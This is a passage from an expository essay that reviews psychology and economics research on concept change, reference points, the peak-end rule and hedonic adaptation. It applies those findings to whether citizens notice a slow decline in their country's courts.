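The chance to win money reduced the shift a little. In Study 3, some students could win $10 each by being among the five most consistent. Judging by the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model, the shift was about 30% smaller among these students than among those given no instructions. Among students who were only told to be consistent, it was larger than among those given no instructions.

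Study 7 most closely resembles the judgments an institution makes. Students acting as members of an ethics board approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

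These results suggest how people could miss an improvement rather than a decline. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to see their own success, because they judge each new case against the better conditions they have created. In a country where ministers have almost stopped telephoning judges, citizens might begin to count a critical speech about a verdict as interference. This kind of shift could hide a decline only if the category narrowed as cases became more common. If ministers telephone judges every week, citizens might stop counting the calls and reserve the word "interference" for dismissals.

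In Study 4, the category "blue" widened as much after a sudden drop in blue dots as after a gradual one, so the drift depends on what people have been seeing and not on how slowly it changed.

### Why the boundary moves

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor discuss one influential explanation, Parducci's range-frequency theory, in which people judge an item by its position in the range and its rank. Suppose dots are spread evenly within each half of a scale from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), and a person calls a dot blue if the average of its position and rank, each expressed from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. When half the dots come from the blue half, her boundary is at 50. When only 6% do, a dot at 35 is bluer than 66% of the dots she sees. Its position is still 0.35, but the average of 0.35 and 0.66 is just over 0.5, so her boundary has moved to about 35.

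The model also predicts a shift in the opposite direction. If 94% of dots came from the blue half, the boundary would move to about 65, and she would no longer call a dot at 60 blue. If the model applied to courts, acts that once counted as mild interference would stop counting when worse ones became common.

Extreme cases also affect judgments. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari found in 2022 that the effect shrank or disappeared when the range of the rare category expanded at the same time. By the same logic, a single outrageous act, such as jailing a judge, could make a telephone call look mild even if such calls had not become more common.

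The psychologist Robert Wilson proposed another model in 2018, in which a person's answer depends on the present dot, the recent dots and her own recent answers. With the signs written out, it is

log odds of "blue" = bias + a × this dot + c × recent answers − b × recent dots

where bluer dots and "blue" answers have higher values, and older dots and answers count for less. After a run of purple dots, the last term makes the next dot seem bluer, much as a low adaptation level would. The term for recent answers works against this, because someone who has said "not blue" many times tends to say it again.

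### Who shows the effect, and how reliably

Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, gave the tasks with dots and research proposals to 60 younger adults and 60 people aged 60 or over. Among those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots, the share of younger adults who called a one-third-blue dot "blue" rose from 19% at the start to 73% at the end. Among older adults, it rose from 30% to 58%. The effect with dots was therefore weaker in older adults but still clear. With research proposals, it was not statistically significant in that group.

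Wilson's model suggests that older people resisted the change in the dots task partly because they repeated their earlier answers more. They also took longer to answer, which may be more relevant to slow decline. In the original experiments, about 0.85 seconds passed between dots and about five seconds between research proposals, and the effect was smallest for the proposals. Devine and colleagues therefore ask whether it would still occur when cases come hours, days or months apart, as they often do outside a laboratory. Each of these experiments took place in a single session.

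The effect has also been small in another task with written statements. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (2024), Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues asked 138 students in Germany whether statements such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw" described mental illness. When statements about clear illness became rare, students counted more of the other statements as illness. But the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time.

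In 2022 Sean Devine and colleagues showed 419 young women a series of computer-generated female bodies. As thin bodies became more common, the women called more of the ambiguous bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, whose Transparent Replications project repeats recent psychology experiments, ran the same task with 201 women and found no significant effect. It did not regard this as strong evidence against the effect, because the task rarely showed the relevant ambiguous bodies. In the group that saw mostly thin bodies, one ambiguous body accounted for only 51 of the last 20,000 images.

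In a reply published by Clearer Thinking (2024), the original researchers agreed that the task should show more ambiguous bodies and that the replication may have been too small. They also combined the two samples and found a significant effect among all 620 women. But two-thirds of those women came from the original study, so the combined result does not independently confirm the original finding. The main coefficient was also much larger in the original study (3.85, 95% confidence interval 3.10 to 4.61) than in the replication (0.53, 95% confidence interval −0.38 to 1.43). If the effect exists in this task, it is probably smaller than the original study suggested.

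Albrecht and Spektor argue that the effect may depend on what people have learned from their society. They write that it appears in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. However, the study of men they cite found that young men's judgements did shift when muscular bodies became more or less common, though not when thin ones did. This still fits their argument if young men have learned to care about muscularity rather than thinness. If the effect does depend on social learning, a result for dots, or even for research ethics, might not apply to courts.

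Confidence may also reduce this drift. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Ammalainen and Eppinger, 2026) reports an experiment with 81 people in which those who were more confident before a category became rare were less likely to apply it wrongly afterwards. If this holds for institutions, a lawyer who is sure what counts as interference should drift less than someone with only a vague idea.

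### The effect of being told the right answer

People who search for rare things often miss them. In a simulated baggage check, people missed a larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. Levari's original study found the opposite mistake, with people calling more dots blue as blue dots became rarer. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that which mistake people make depends partly on whether they learn after each answer if they were right. It reported results from 51 people who saw the share of blue dots fall from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people again called more dots blue, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue.

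Suppose someone misclassifies a fifth of the blue dots and a fifth of the others. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, she misses ten and raises ten false alarms. If only ten are blue, she misses two and raises 18 false alarms. With feedback, she learns that nearly all her mistakes are now false alarms, so she says "blue" less often. Without it, she notices only that she is saying "blue" less often than before, and may start saying it more in case she is missing some.

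Later studies found similar effects with feedback but less consistent ones without it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls. When Ts became rare, people with feedback missed more of them, while people without it more often reported a T that wasn't there. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells became rare, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

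Albrecht and Spektor's simulation may show the effect of feedback too. They trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it came to favour the more common category, unlike the people in Levari's studies. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to explain the human effect. But the network learned from the correct answers, and people who are told the correct answers also shift towards the common category.

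### When violations become common

There is little evidence for the reverse case, in which a category narrows as its members become common. The direct test, Levari's Study 5, had 22 participants, used only dots and stopped at 50% blue, so blue dots never became the majority. Speerforck and colleagues write that testing the reverse case for mental illness is important and still needs to be done.

In one sense, every experiment with dots also tests what happens when a category becomes common, because purple dots become common as blue ones become rare, and a person who widens "blue" necessarily narrows "purple". Which category one names hardly matters with colours, but it may matter with ethics, because people might treat "unethical" as the thing to look for and "ethical" as everything else. The experiments with research proposals made unethical ones rarer, so they do not show whether people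 would tolerate more if unethical proposals became common.

Feedback could even protect people against this. Suppose 90 of 100 acts are violations, and a citizen misjudges a fifth of the violations and a fifth of the other acts. She misses 18 violations but raises only two false alarms, so if a trustworthy source tells her about her mistakes, she should become more willing to call an act a violation. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding consistent with this. After a series with many targets and feedback, people were more willing to report targets in the next series.

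Rulings by a constitutional court could provide such feedback, if citizens pay attention to them. But a government that controls the court can corrupt this feedback. If the court declares one violation after another lawful, a citizen who trusts it will conclude that she has been raising false alarms. She would then narrow her idea of a violation because she had learned from misleading experience.

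### Wrongdoing that grows by degrees

In the experiments on categories, people judged items in random order. But wrongdoing often gets worse step by step, and people may then compare each act with the one just before it. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Their participants acted as auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins. The estimates became inflated gradually for some participants and all at once for others. Participants were more likely to accept the inflated estimates when the inflation had been gradual.

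Gino and Bazerman attribute at least part of this effect to a failure to notice gradual erosion. But the auditors may have had another reason to accept the estimates. An auditor who can't count the coins has to rely partly on earlier estimates to judge what is plausible. A small rise might mean only that the next jar holds a little more, while a large jump calls for an explanation. Her mistake would then be trusting the earlier estimates, some of which were already inflated. An independent count every few rounds would help her even if her eyesight and standards stayed the same.

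The 2009 study also calls for caution because Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four later papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing, and the 2009 study was not one of the four, but an independent replication would be more useful here than usual.

People may also get used to their own dishonesty. In a 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues, people advised a partner about the amount of money in a jar. When they benefited from exaggerating, their exaggerations grew over time. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as the exaggerations grew, and a larger drop in its response predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next decision. An official who bends a rule slightly may therefore find it easier to bend it further the next time.

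### Repeated reports of the same wrongdoing

Daniel Effron's *The Moral Repetition Effect* (2022) reported seven experiments with 3,301 people, who rated wrongful acts as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had read descriptions of them before. Repetition also made the acts less upsetting, which seems to explain much of the effect. When Effron told participants to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion, the effect disappeared.

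Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron ran the experiment outside the laboratory in 2023. They texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing in these headlines as less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them. More repetitions generally made them more lenient. Repetition also made invented reports seem more likely to be true.

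A citizen who hears for the tenth time that the government dismissed a judge may be more certain that it happened but less angry about it. She has noticed the loss and remembers it, so an index or a reminder would not help her much, and a reminder might even make her less angry.

Participants in Effron's studies read about the same act repeatedly. A government that weakens the courts usually commits a series of different acts, and the tenth dismissal may seem worse than the first because it reveals a pattern. Effron's findings therefore apply more directly to a single scandal that stays in the news for weeks than to ten scandals over ten years. The findings also concern how people judge an act when they think about it, and a person who is less upset may still vote against the government responsible.

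### Less evidence for decline than for improvement

*The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2017), by Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein, reports ten studies of when people decide that a series of small changes adds up to a lasting one. People needed less evidence to conclude that something had declined than that it had improved, which suggests that they are not generally slow to conclude that things have got worse. A few poor grades or bad games were enough for them to decide that a student's intellect or an athlete's ability had changed for the worse, but they dismissed the same number of good results as luck.

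In another of the studies, the researchers gave people identical graphs about the economy or public health and said they showed either decline or improvement. People found the change more meaningful if they thought it was a decline. They were also more willing to bet real money that bad luck would continue than that good luck would. O'Brien and Klein attribute this to a belief that good things can easily lose their good qualities, while bad things rarely gain them.

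This agrees with Levari's main result, since both would lead people to underestimate progress. The conflict with Gino and Bazerman is harder to resolve. The studies may concern different steps of the same judgement. O'Brien and Klein's participants considered signs they could already recognise as bad, such as a poor grade, and decided how many amounted to decline. Gino and Bazerman's auditors first had to recognise an estimate as bad. If each year's courts seem acceptable next to last year's, a citizen who would declare a decline after only three bad years may never count even one. Her low threshold should help her notice decline when the losses come as recognisable events, such as dismissals.

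A low threshold for declaring decline also produces false alarms. In a 2023 study, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining, although people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality had stayed about the same over time. Suppose 20% of institutions are getting worse, and people report a decline in 80% of those and in 50% of the rest. Only 29% of the institutions they complain about are then in decline. These people would notice most declines, but a government could cite their many earlier false alarms to dismiss a true complaint.

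## Experiments on gains, losses and remembered sequences

If the courts decline steadily and a person's standard of comparison falls with them, the gap she feels levels off at s/a, where s is the yearly loss and a is the share of the gap that her standard closes each year. The earlier examples assumed that a was a quarter. Researchers have tried to measure how far the standard moves, mostly by asking students about stock prices, and have found that it moves further after a gain than after a loss.

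### How far the standard moves

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked 138 finance students to imagine that they had bought a stock for $30 and were delighted last month to find it at $36. The students then said what price today would make them just as happy as that news did. A student who still judged by the $30 purchase price would answer $36, while one who had come to think of $36 as normal would need another $6 rise, to $42. The average answer was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had moved by $4.24, or 71% of the gain.

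Another 141 students imagined that the stock had dropped to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. They answered $21.49 on average, so their reference point had moved by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss. Both calculations assume that a $6 gap feels the same wherever the reference point is.

If these shares applied to every step of a long trend, a steady gain would leave a felt gap of 1.4 times the yearly step (1/0.71), and a steady loss a gap of 2.4 times (1/0.42). People would therefore notice a slow decline more than an equally slow improvement. Losses also tend to weigh 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains of the same size, which would widen the difference. Even so, courts that lose 1 point a year would never seem more than 2.4 points worse than normal.

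The students answered about a single price change and a single month, so we don't know whether a tenth loss would move their standard as far as the first. The time between losses also matters. If the standard kept closing 42% of the gap every month, almost none of the gap would remain after a year, and people who had a loss every year would feel only the latest one.

Participants have nothing at stake when profits are imaginary, so the researchers also ran an experiment with real money. In one round, 100 students learned that a stock they had bought at $20 had fallen to $14, and that a coin toss would move it to $18 or $10. Before the toss, they named the lowest price at which they would sell. The experimenters then drew a buying price at random and bought the stock if this price was at least as high as the student's. Under this rule, students do best by naming what the gamble is worth to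 them.

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choices, that price reveals the student's reference point. A student who still compares outcomes with $20 sees every outcome as a loss. She is willing to gamble to win some of the money back, so she asks for more than $14. A student who has accepted $14 as normal sees an even chance of gaining or losing $4. She dislikes the possible loss more than she likes the possible gain, so she asks for less than $14.

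In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated both methods with students in China, Korea and the United States. The table gives all the results as shares of the $6 change, along with the gap each share implies for a steady trend. A share above 100% means the standard moved past the new price.

| Experiment | Shift after a gain | Shift after a loss | Gap in a steady gain, in yearly steps | Gap in a steady loss, in yearly steps |
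|---|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire, US | 71% | 42% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Second questionnaire, US | 61% | 43% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Second questionnaire, China and Korea | 103% | 70% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First paid experiment, US | 96% | 86% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second paid experiment, US | 110% | 82% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Second paid experiment, China and Korea | 111% | 92% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The reference point moved further after a gain than after a loss in every experiment, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the method. With money at stake, students seemed to adjust almost fully to losses, so a steady decline would hardly feel worse than its latest step. These paid results are less secure than they look, because calculating a reference point required the researchers to assume how quickly people's sensitivity diminishes as gains and losses grow. In the second study they measured this first, but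 the measured values produced a reference point for only 20–30% of the answers, so they used a value that produced one for most answers. The difference between gains and losses appeared with every value they tried.

Arkes and colleagues think people adjust their standards partly to please themselves. Adjusting to a gain lets a person count some of it as won and enjoy the next gain afresh. Adjusting to a loss means admitting it, and any further loss will hurt more. The researchers expected people to accept a change more readily if something marked the old episode as closed, so they had some students sell the stock and buy it back at the same price. American students' standards then moved further in most of the comparisons, but in the second study a forced sale slightly reduced the shift among Chinese and Korean students. An election or a new constitution might similarly mark a period in a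 country's past as closed, but these results give little idea whether that would increase or reduce the shift in people's standards.

### Which past levels count

The s/a result depends on people gradually forgetting the level they started from. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) tested whether this happens in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*. They showed 55 students 63 graphs of a stock's price since its purchase, and asked for the neutral selling price, at which the students would feel neither happy nor unhappy. For example, one stock went from €250 to €200 to €150 and back to €200, while another went from €150 to €200 to €250 and back to €200. The two stocks had the same current, highest, lowest and average prices but different purchase prices, and the neutral price was €235 for the first and €182 for the second.

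Overall, the purchase price had about 50% of the weight in the students' reference points, the current price 30%, and all the prices in between 20%. The highest price hardly mattered once the researchers accounted for the other prices. In an earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy, people were most willing to sell at the highest price so far, which Gneezy took to be their reference point. But a stock at its highest price is also above its average price, so it is hard to tell from selling decisions alone whether people use the highest price or the average as their reference point.

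The version published in 2011, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, concluded that reference prices are "not recursive". The students kept giving the starting price a large weight, instead of only adjusting their previous reference price towards the newest price, as people do in the s/a model.

This changes the prediction for a slow decline. If courts fall from 100 to 50 over 50 years, a citizen with the students' weights has a standard of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 75, which is 80. The courts then seem 30 points worse than normal, compared with 4 in the earlier example. The gap grows by 0.6 points a year and passes the protest threshold of 10 points after 17 years.

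However, the students could see the whole price history on one screen, and each graph had at most about ten prices. A citizen has to remember the courts' history or look it up. Unlike other starting levels, a purchase price also determines whether a sale makes a profit. Citizens have no purchase price for a court system, and the nearest equivalent may be the state of the courts when they first paid attention to them. Someone who first paid attention in year 30 of the decline, when the courts stood at 70, would feel a gap of only 12 points in year 50.

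The averages also hide large differences between people. Sixteen students relied mostly on the purchase price, eight on the current price, and thirty on a mixture. If citizens differ as much, some will be outraged by a decline that others barely notice, even if they all know the same facts.

### Judging by what one expected

Some economists think people compare outcomes with what they expected rather than with anything in the past. In the best-known theory of this kind, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a worker who expected a 5% rise and gets 2% feels a loss, although her pay has gone up.

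Earlier experiments on reference dependence had mixed results. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, suspected that this was because experimenters assumed everyone minds losses more than they enjoy gains. In two experiments with 1,524 people, they first measured how each person weighed gains against losses, and found that about a quarter cared more about gains.

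In one experiment, 500 students chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. When the $20 was likely, they chose to do about 26% more work than when it was unlikely. The theory that people judge outcomes against their expectations can explain this. Someone who expects $20 will experience a small wage as a loss, and she can reduce that loss by working more. A standard based on the past cannot explain the difference, because the students' past was the same in both cases.

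As predicted, the effect was larger among students who were more averse to losses. Students who cared more about gains were predicted to work less when the $20 was likely, but on average they worked slightly more. In the other experiment, where people could exchange one small object for another, those who cared more about gains did respond in the predicted direction. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter a great deal but are probably not the only factor.

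People's expectations could make a decline even harder to notice than a slowly moving standard would. Suppose the quality of the courts falls by one point this year. Citizens who expected that fall would feel no gap, those who expected no change would feel a gap of one point, however long the decline had lasted, and those who expected a one-point improvement would feel a gap of two. A government could therefore avoid some discontent by convincing people that all courts are corrupt before it weakens its own. A government that had promised better courts would disappoint people even if the courts stayed the same.

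### How people rate an episode afterwards

Experiments on pain have shown that when people look back over a whole period, their judgment of how bad it was can differ from the sum of what they felt at the time.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for a minute. In a separate trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for a minute, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When the men had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it involved more total pain. Seventeen of the 21 men whose discomfort had clearly eased at the end chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the 11 who had felt little or no relief.

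Kahneman and colleagues explain this by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge a past experience by its most intense and last moments. In an earlier study they describe, people read ratings of someone else's discomfort, made every five minutes, and judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. Averaging the worst and last ratings gives 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one.

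The length of an experience plays no part in the rule, and people do seem to give it little weight, a tendency called duration neglect. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, which lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their later judgements depended mainly on the worst and final moments, and length made no significant difference. The same was true of the doctors and nurses who judged how much each patient had suffered. People can neglect length even when they remember it. About half the men in the cold-water study knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice.

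*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (2025) considers the ethics of applying this finding by making a procedure longer so that patients remember it as less bad. Shortly before people judge its record, a government could similarly restore a little of what it had taken away.

The peak-end rule applies to feelings and not to the state of the courts, so its implications for slow decline depend on how people's standards move. In the earlier example, a sudden and a slow loss of 50 points cause the same total discontent. But discontent over the sudden loss peaks at 50 and ends near 0 decades later, for an average of 25, while discontent over the slow loss has a peak and an end of about 4. People would therefore remember the sudden loss as about six times as bad. If they instead keep the starting level in mind, as the students with the stock graphs did, discontent over the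 slow decline is greatest at the end. Its peak and end are then both 30, twice the average gap over the 50 years.

### Where the peak-end rule fails

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. The worst or best moment and the final one together correlated at 0.58 with people's later judgements, while the length of the experience had almost no correlation with them. But the average of all the moments predicted the judgements about equally well. An experience with a terrible peak usually has a bad average too, so a high correlation doesn't prove that people ignore everything else.

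In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected about 130,000 reports of momentary well-being from 1,889 people over four weeks, then asked them to look back on how they had felt. Peaks and ends influenced these later judgements more than their share of the average would justify, though the size of the effect varied with the wording of the question. The best, worst and final weeks also had more influence than single moments, which suggests that people can apply this peak-end rule to fairly long stretches of time.

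Other studies find little or no effect. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. An earlier study had found that people were less satisfied with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone, but the researchers could not reproduce that result. In *Recalling Experiences*, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt report two studies of couples in which the plain average of momentary satisfaction best matched people's later view of their relationship, though some other summaries did almost as well.

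Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review when the peak-end rule holds. It works best for intense experiences with a clear end, such as a painful medical procedure. For ordinary days and holidays, averages predict people's judgements better. In one study they cite, the influence of peaks and ends also faded between three and seven weeks after the event, and people then relied more on general beliefs about that kind of event. Twenty years of slightly worse courts are neither intense nor recent, so the rule may have little to do with how people remember them.

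*The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* reports a 2022 survey of 399 people. They gave higher ratings to both their good and their bad feelings when they rated a whole week than when they rated each day. This may reflect how people summarise a longer period rather than any error of memory. People could therefore sound more upset when asked about "the past 20 years" than when asked once a year, even if they remembered everything correctly.

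### Falling sequences

People also care about the order in which good and bad things happen, and may prefer a sequence that improves even if they would want a single treat sooner. In 1993 George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people to plan free restaurant dinners. Most of those who preferred French food to Greek wanted a French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when they had to plan both a French dinner and a Greek one, a majority put the French dinner second.

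We would expect this preference if standards move and losses hurt more than gains please. Someone whose salary rises from $40,000 to $50,000 to $60,000 experiences two gains. Someone who earns the same salaries in reverse order experiences two losses, although her total earnings are the same. Kahneman and colleagues also cite work by Hsee and Robert Abelson in which people's satisfaction depended on how fast things were getting better or worse. This suggests that a slow decline should hurt less than a fast one, even among people who notice it. In the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, the overall trend of an experience affected later judgements less than its peak and end did.

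The dislike of falling sequences also depends on whether people see the events as one sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked people to schedule two weekend visits, one to friends and one to an unpleasant aunt. When the visits were a week apart, about nine in ten people wanted to see the aunt first, so that things would improve. When the visits were six months apart, only about half did, apparently because many people thought of them as separate events.

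A citizen who sees 20 years of declining court ratings on one graph can view them as a sequence, as someone planning two consecutive weekends does. She would probably dislike the decline more than a flat line with the same average. If she had seen the same ratings one at a time, a year apart, she might never have thought of them as a sequence. In that case, the graph would change her opinion even if she had remembered every rating correctly.

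Most long declines have no obvious start. Historians may disagree by ten years about when a country's courts began to deteriorate, and a government can choose a starting year that makes its record look good. The students gave a large weight to the purchase price, but when a decline has no clear start, it is unclear which level should get that weight.

The decline has no single end either. In the cold-water study, the last moment was the same for everyone and nothing followed it. A citizen judging the courts during a decline has to treat today as the end, and next year the end will be different. If she is asked just after a popular verdict, the courts may seem to be recovering. A change of government can later mark an end. People who speak of Hungary's "16 years under Orbán" give the decline a start, an end and a length. The phrase may also make the length count for more. Li and colleagues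 cite evidence that people give weight to duration when something draws attention to it or presents the episode as one extended event.

Hardly anyone follows the whole decline as closely as a patient who rates her pain every minute. A judge who served throughout might remember a good beginning, several shocking moments and a bad end. A citizen who went to court once, over a parking fine in the eighth year, has no series of experiences with a peak or an end to remember. She has to judge those decades by what other people have told her and what she believes about the government.

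## Surveys of life satisfaction and the role of explanation

People are poor judges of how a long period felt, so researchers also ask them how satisfied they are at the time and repeat the question every year. These panel surveys are the best evidence on hedonic adaptation because they can show whether a person's satisfaction returns to its earlier level after a lasting change. In the most famous study of the subject, however, researchers questioned people only once.

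### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in the Illinois lottery with people recently paralysed in accidents. They also interviewed people who lived in the same areas as the winners. Everyone rated their present happiness, past happiness and enjoyment of everyday activities, such as talking with a friend, on a scale from 0 to 5.

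| Group | People | Happiness now | Happiness earlier, from memory | Enjoyment of everyday activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Neighbours | 22 | 3.82 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 4.41 | 3.48 |

The winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours. The accident victims rated their happiness 0.86 points below the neighbours', although later writers often described them as about as happy as everyone else. Brickman and colleagues had predicted from Helson's theory that a big win would spoil small pleasures and an accident would improve them. The ratings of everyday pleasures fitted only the first half of this prediction, since the winners enjoyed them less than the neighbours did but the victims enjoyed them no more.

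None of this can show adaptation over time, because nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won. The win may have made them happier for a while, or it may never have made them much happier. The only evidence about the past is what people remembered, and Brickman and colleagues suspected that the accident victims remembered their old lives too fondly.

The groups were also very small. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Among players with the same chance of winning, the size of the prize depended only on luck, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the money. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, with no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effect on happiness was smaller. If the effect on life satisfaction grows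 in proportion to the prize, $1 million would add almost 0.4 standard deviations. A study with 22 people in each group would miss a difference that size more than three times out of four.

### Following the same people for years

Participants in Germany's Socio-Economic Panel have rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year since 1984. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues used 15 years of these ratings from over 24,000 people to study marriage and widowhood. On average, people returned towards their earlier level of satisfaction after an initial reaction, but those who had reacted strongly were still far from it years later. An average can easily hide such lasting changes. If marriage permanently raised satisfaction by a point in half of all couples and lowered it by a point in the other half, the average would not change.

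Richard Lucas later studied other events in the German panel and a similar British one (Association for Psychological Science, *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*). In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used a different method to test for adaptation in the German data. The table combines these results with those of the Swedish study.

| Change | Life satisfaction afterwards |
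|---|---|
| Marriage | Returned to its earlier level within about two years |
| Death of a spouse | Mostly returned after about seven years |
| Divorce | Did not fully return (Lucas), or may have done (Clark and colleagues) |
| Unemployment | Did not fully return, even after people found new jobs (Lucas); men adapted little while it lasted (Clark and colleagues) |
| Disability | Fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered (Lucas) |
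| Lottery prize | Rose and stayed higher for over a decade |

Researchers have reached different conclusions from some of the same data. Clark and colleagues' estimates for divorce were compatible with complete adaptation but did not establish it. For disability, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) analysed the British panel with a different statistical model and estimated that people recovered 30% to 50% of their loss in life satisfaction.

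Researchers also disagree about income. One analysis of the German panel found that people got used to a large pay rise within a year, while the benefit of higher status lasted up to five years. *People do not adapt* (Kaiser, 2020) found no adaptation to income in German data from 1984 to 2015 or British data from 1996 to 2017. A chapter summary by Replication Index (April 2026) concludes that well-being stays low during long unemployment and improves when people find work, and that a better home can lastingly increase people's satisfaction with their housing.

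These results have changed how psychologists think about happiness. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, researchers now widely accept that lasting changes in happiness occur, although most people's happiness is fairly stable. Many psychologists used to believe that everyone has a set point, a natural level of happiness to which they return after almost anything.

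Part of the confusion comes from treating people's moods and their judgements of their lives as the same thing. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) separated the two, combining 188 publications that covered 65,911 people and eight events, four in the family and four at work. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on judgements than on mood. The birth of a child tended to lift parents' mood while lowering their satisfaction. A citizen could likewise be as cheerful as ever and still judge that her country was getting worse.

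All these events have a date, unlike slow decline. Frijters, Krekel and Ulker (2022) come closer to the question of slow change in *Should Bads Be Inflicted All at Once, Like Machiavelli Said?*, which tests Machiavelli's advice that rulers should inflict injuries all together so that people feel them less. They studied twelve kinds of bad event and six kinds of good event in an Australian panel. Once people had suffered about two bad events in a period, each further one did disproportionate harm, so it was better to spread them out. But the difference was small, since even spreading every bad event perfectly evenly across people and years would reduce the total harm by no more than 12%.

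This is close to the earlier model with a moving standard, in which sudden and slow losses cause the same total discontent. It gives little support to the idea that a loss hurts much less when it comes in stages. But an illness followed by a divorce is two misfortunes, each large enough to notice, and twenty small cuts to one freedom may affect people differently.

### When the scale itself stretches

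People can give the same answer on a ten-point life satisfaction scale even as their lives change. Germans' average satisfaction stayed at about 7 between 1991 and 2022, although the country became much richer. The usual explanation is that people's expectations rose with their incomes, so they felt no better. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, examines another possibility, that people did feel better but now expect more of a life before they give it a high score.

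Suppose that losing a job always lowers happiness by 6 units. If each point on the survey scale stands for 10 units, reported satisfaction falls by 0.6 points. If people later picture a much better life as a "10", so that each point stands for 20 units, average happiness could double from 70 to 140 units while the average answer stayed at 7. Losing a job would then lower reported satisfaction by only 0.3 points. A stretching scale should therefore make major events seem to matter less over the years.

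Harrison tested this with about 650,000 answers from the German panel. Of the 13 events considered at first, seven dropped out because they did not change satisfaction consistently in every five-year period, which suggests that many events have little effect on reported satisfaction. Five remained: starting a relationship, moving in with a partner, separation, unemployment and the death of a partner. Their average effect fell by about 35% between the early 1990s and the early 2020s. If a change in how people use the scale caused all of this fall, an average answer of 7.4 today would correspond to about 11 on the 1990s scale, which only went up to 10.

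That conversion is a reason for caution about the whole calculation. The effects of separation and bereavement showed no clear change, and the average effect fell by only about 20% when Harrison left out people who had already been through the event. Harrison also cannot rule out that unemployment actually hurts less than it did in the 1990s.

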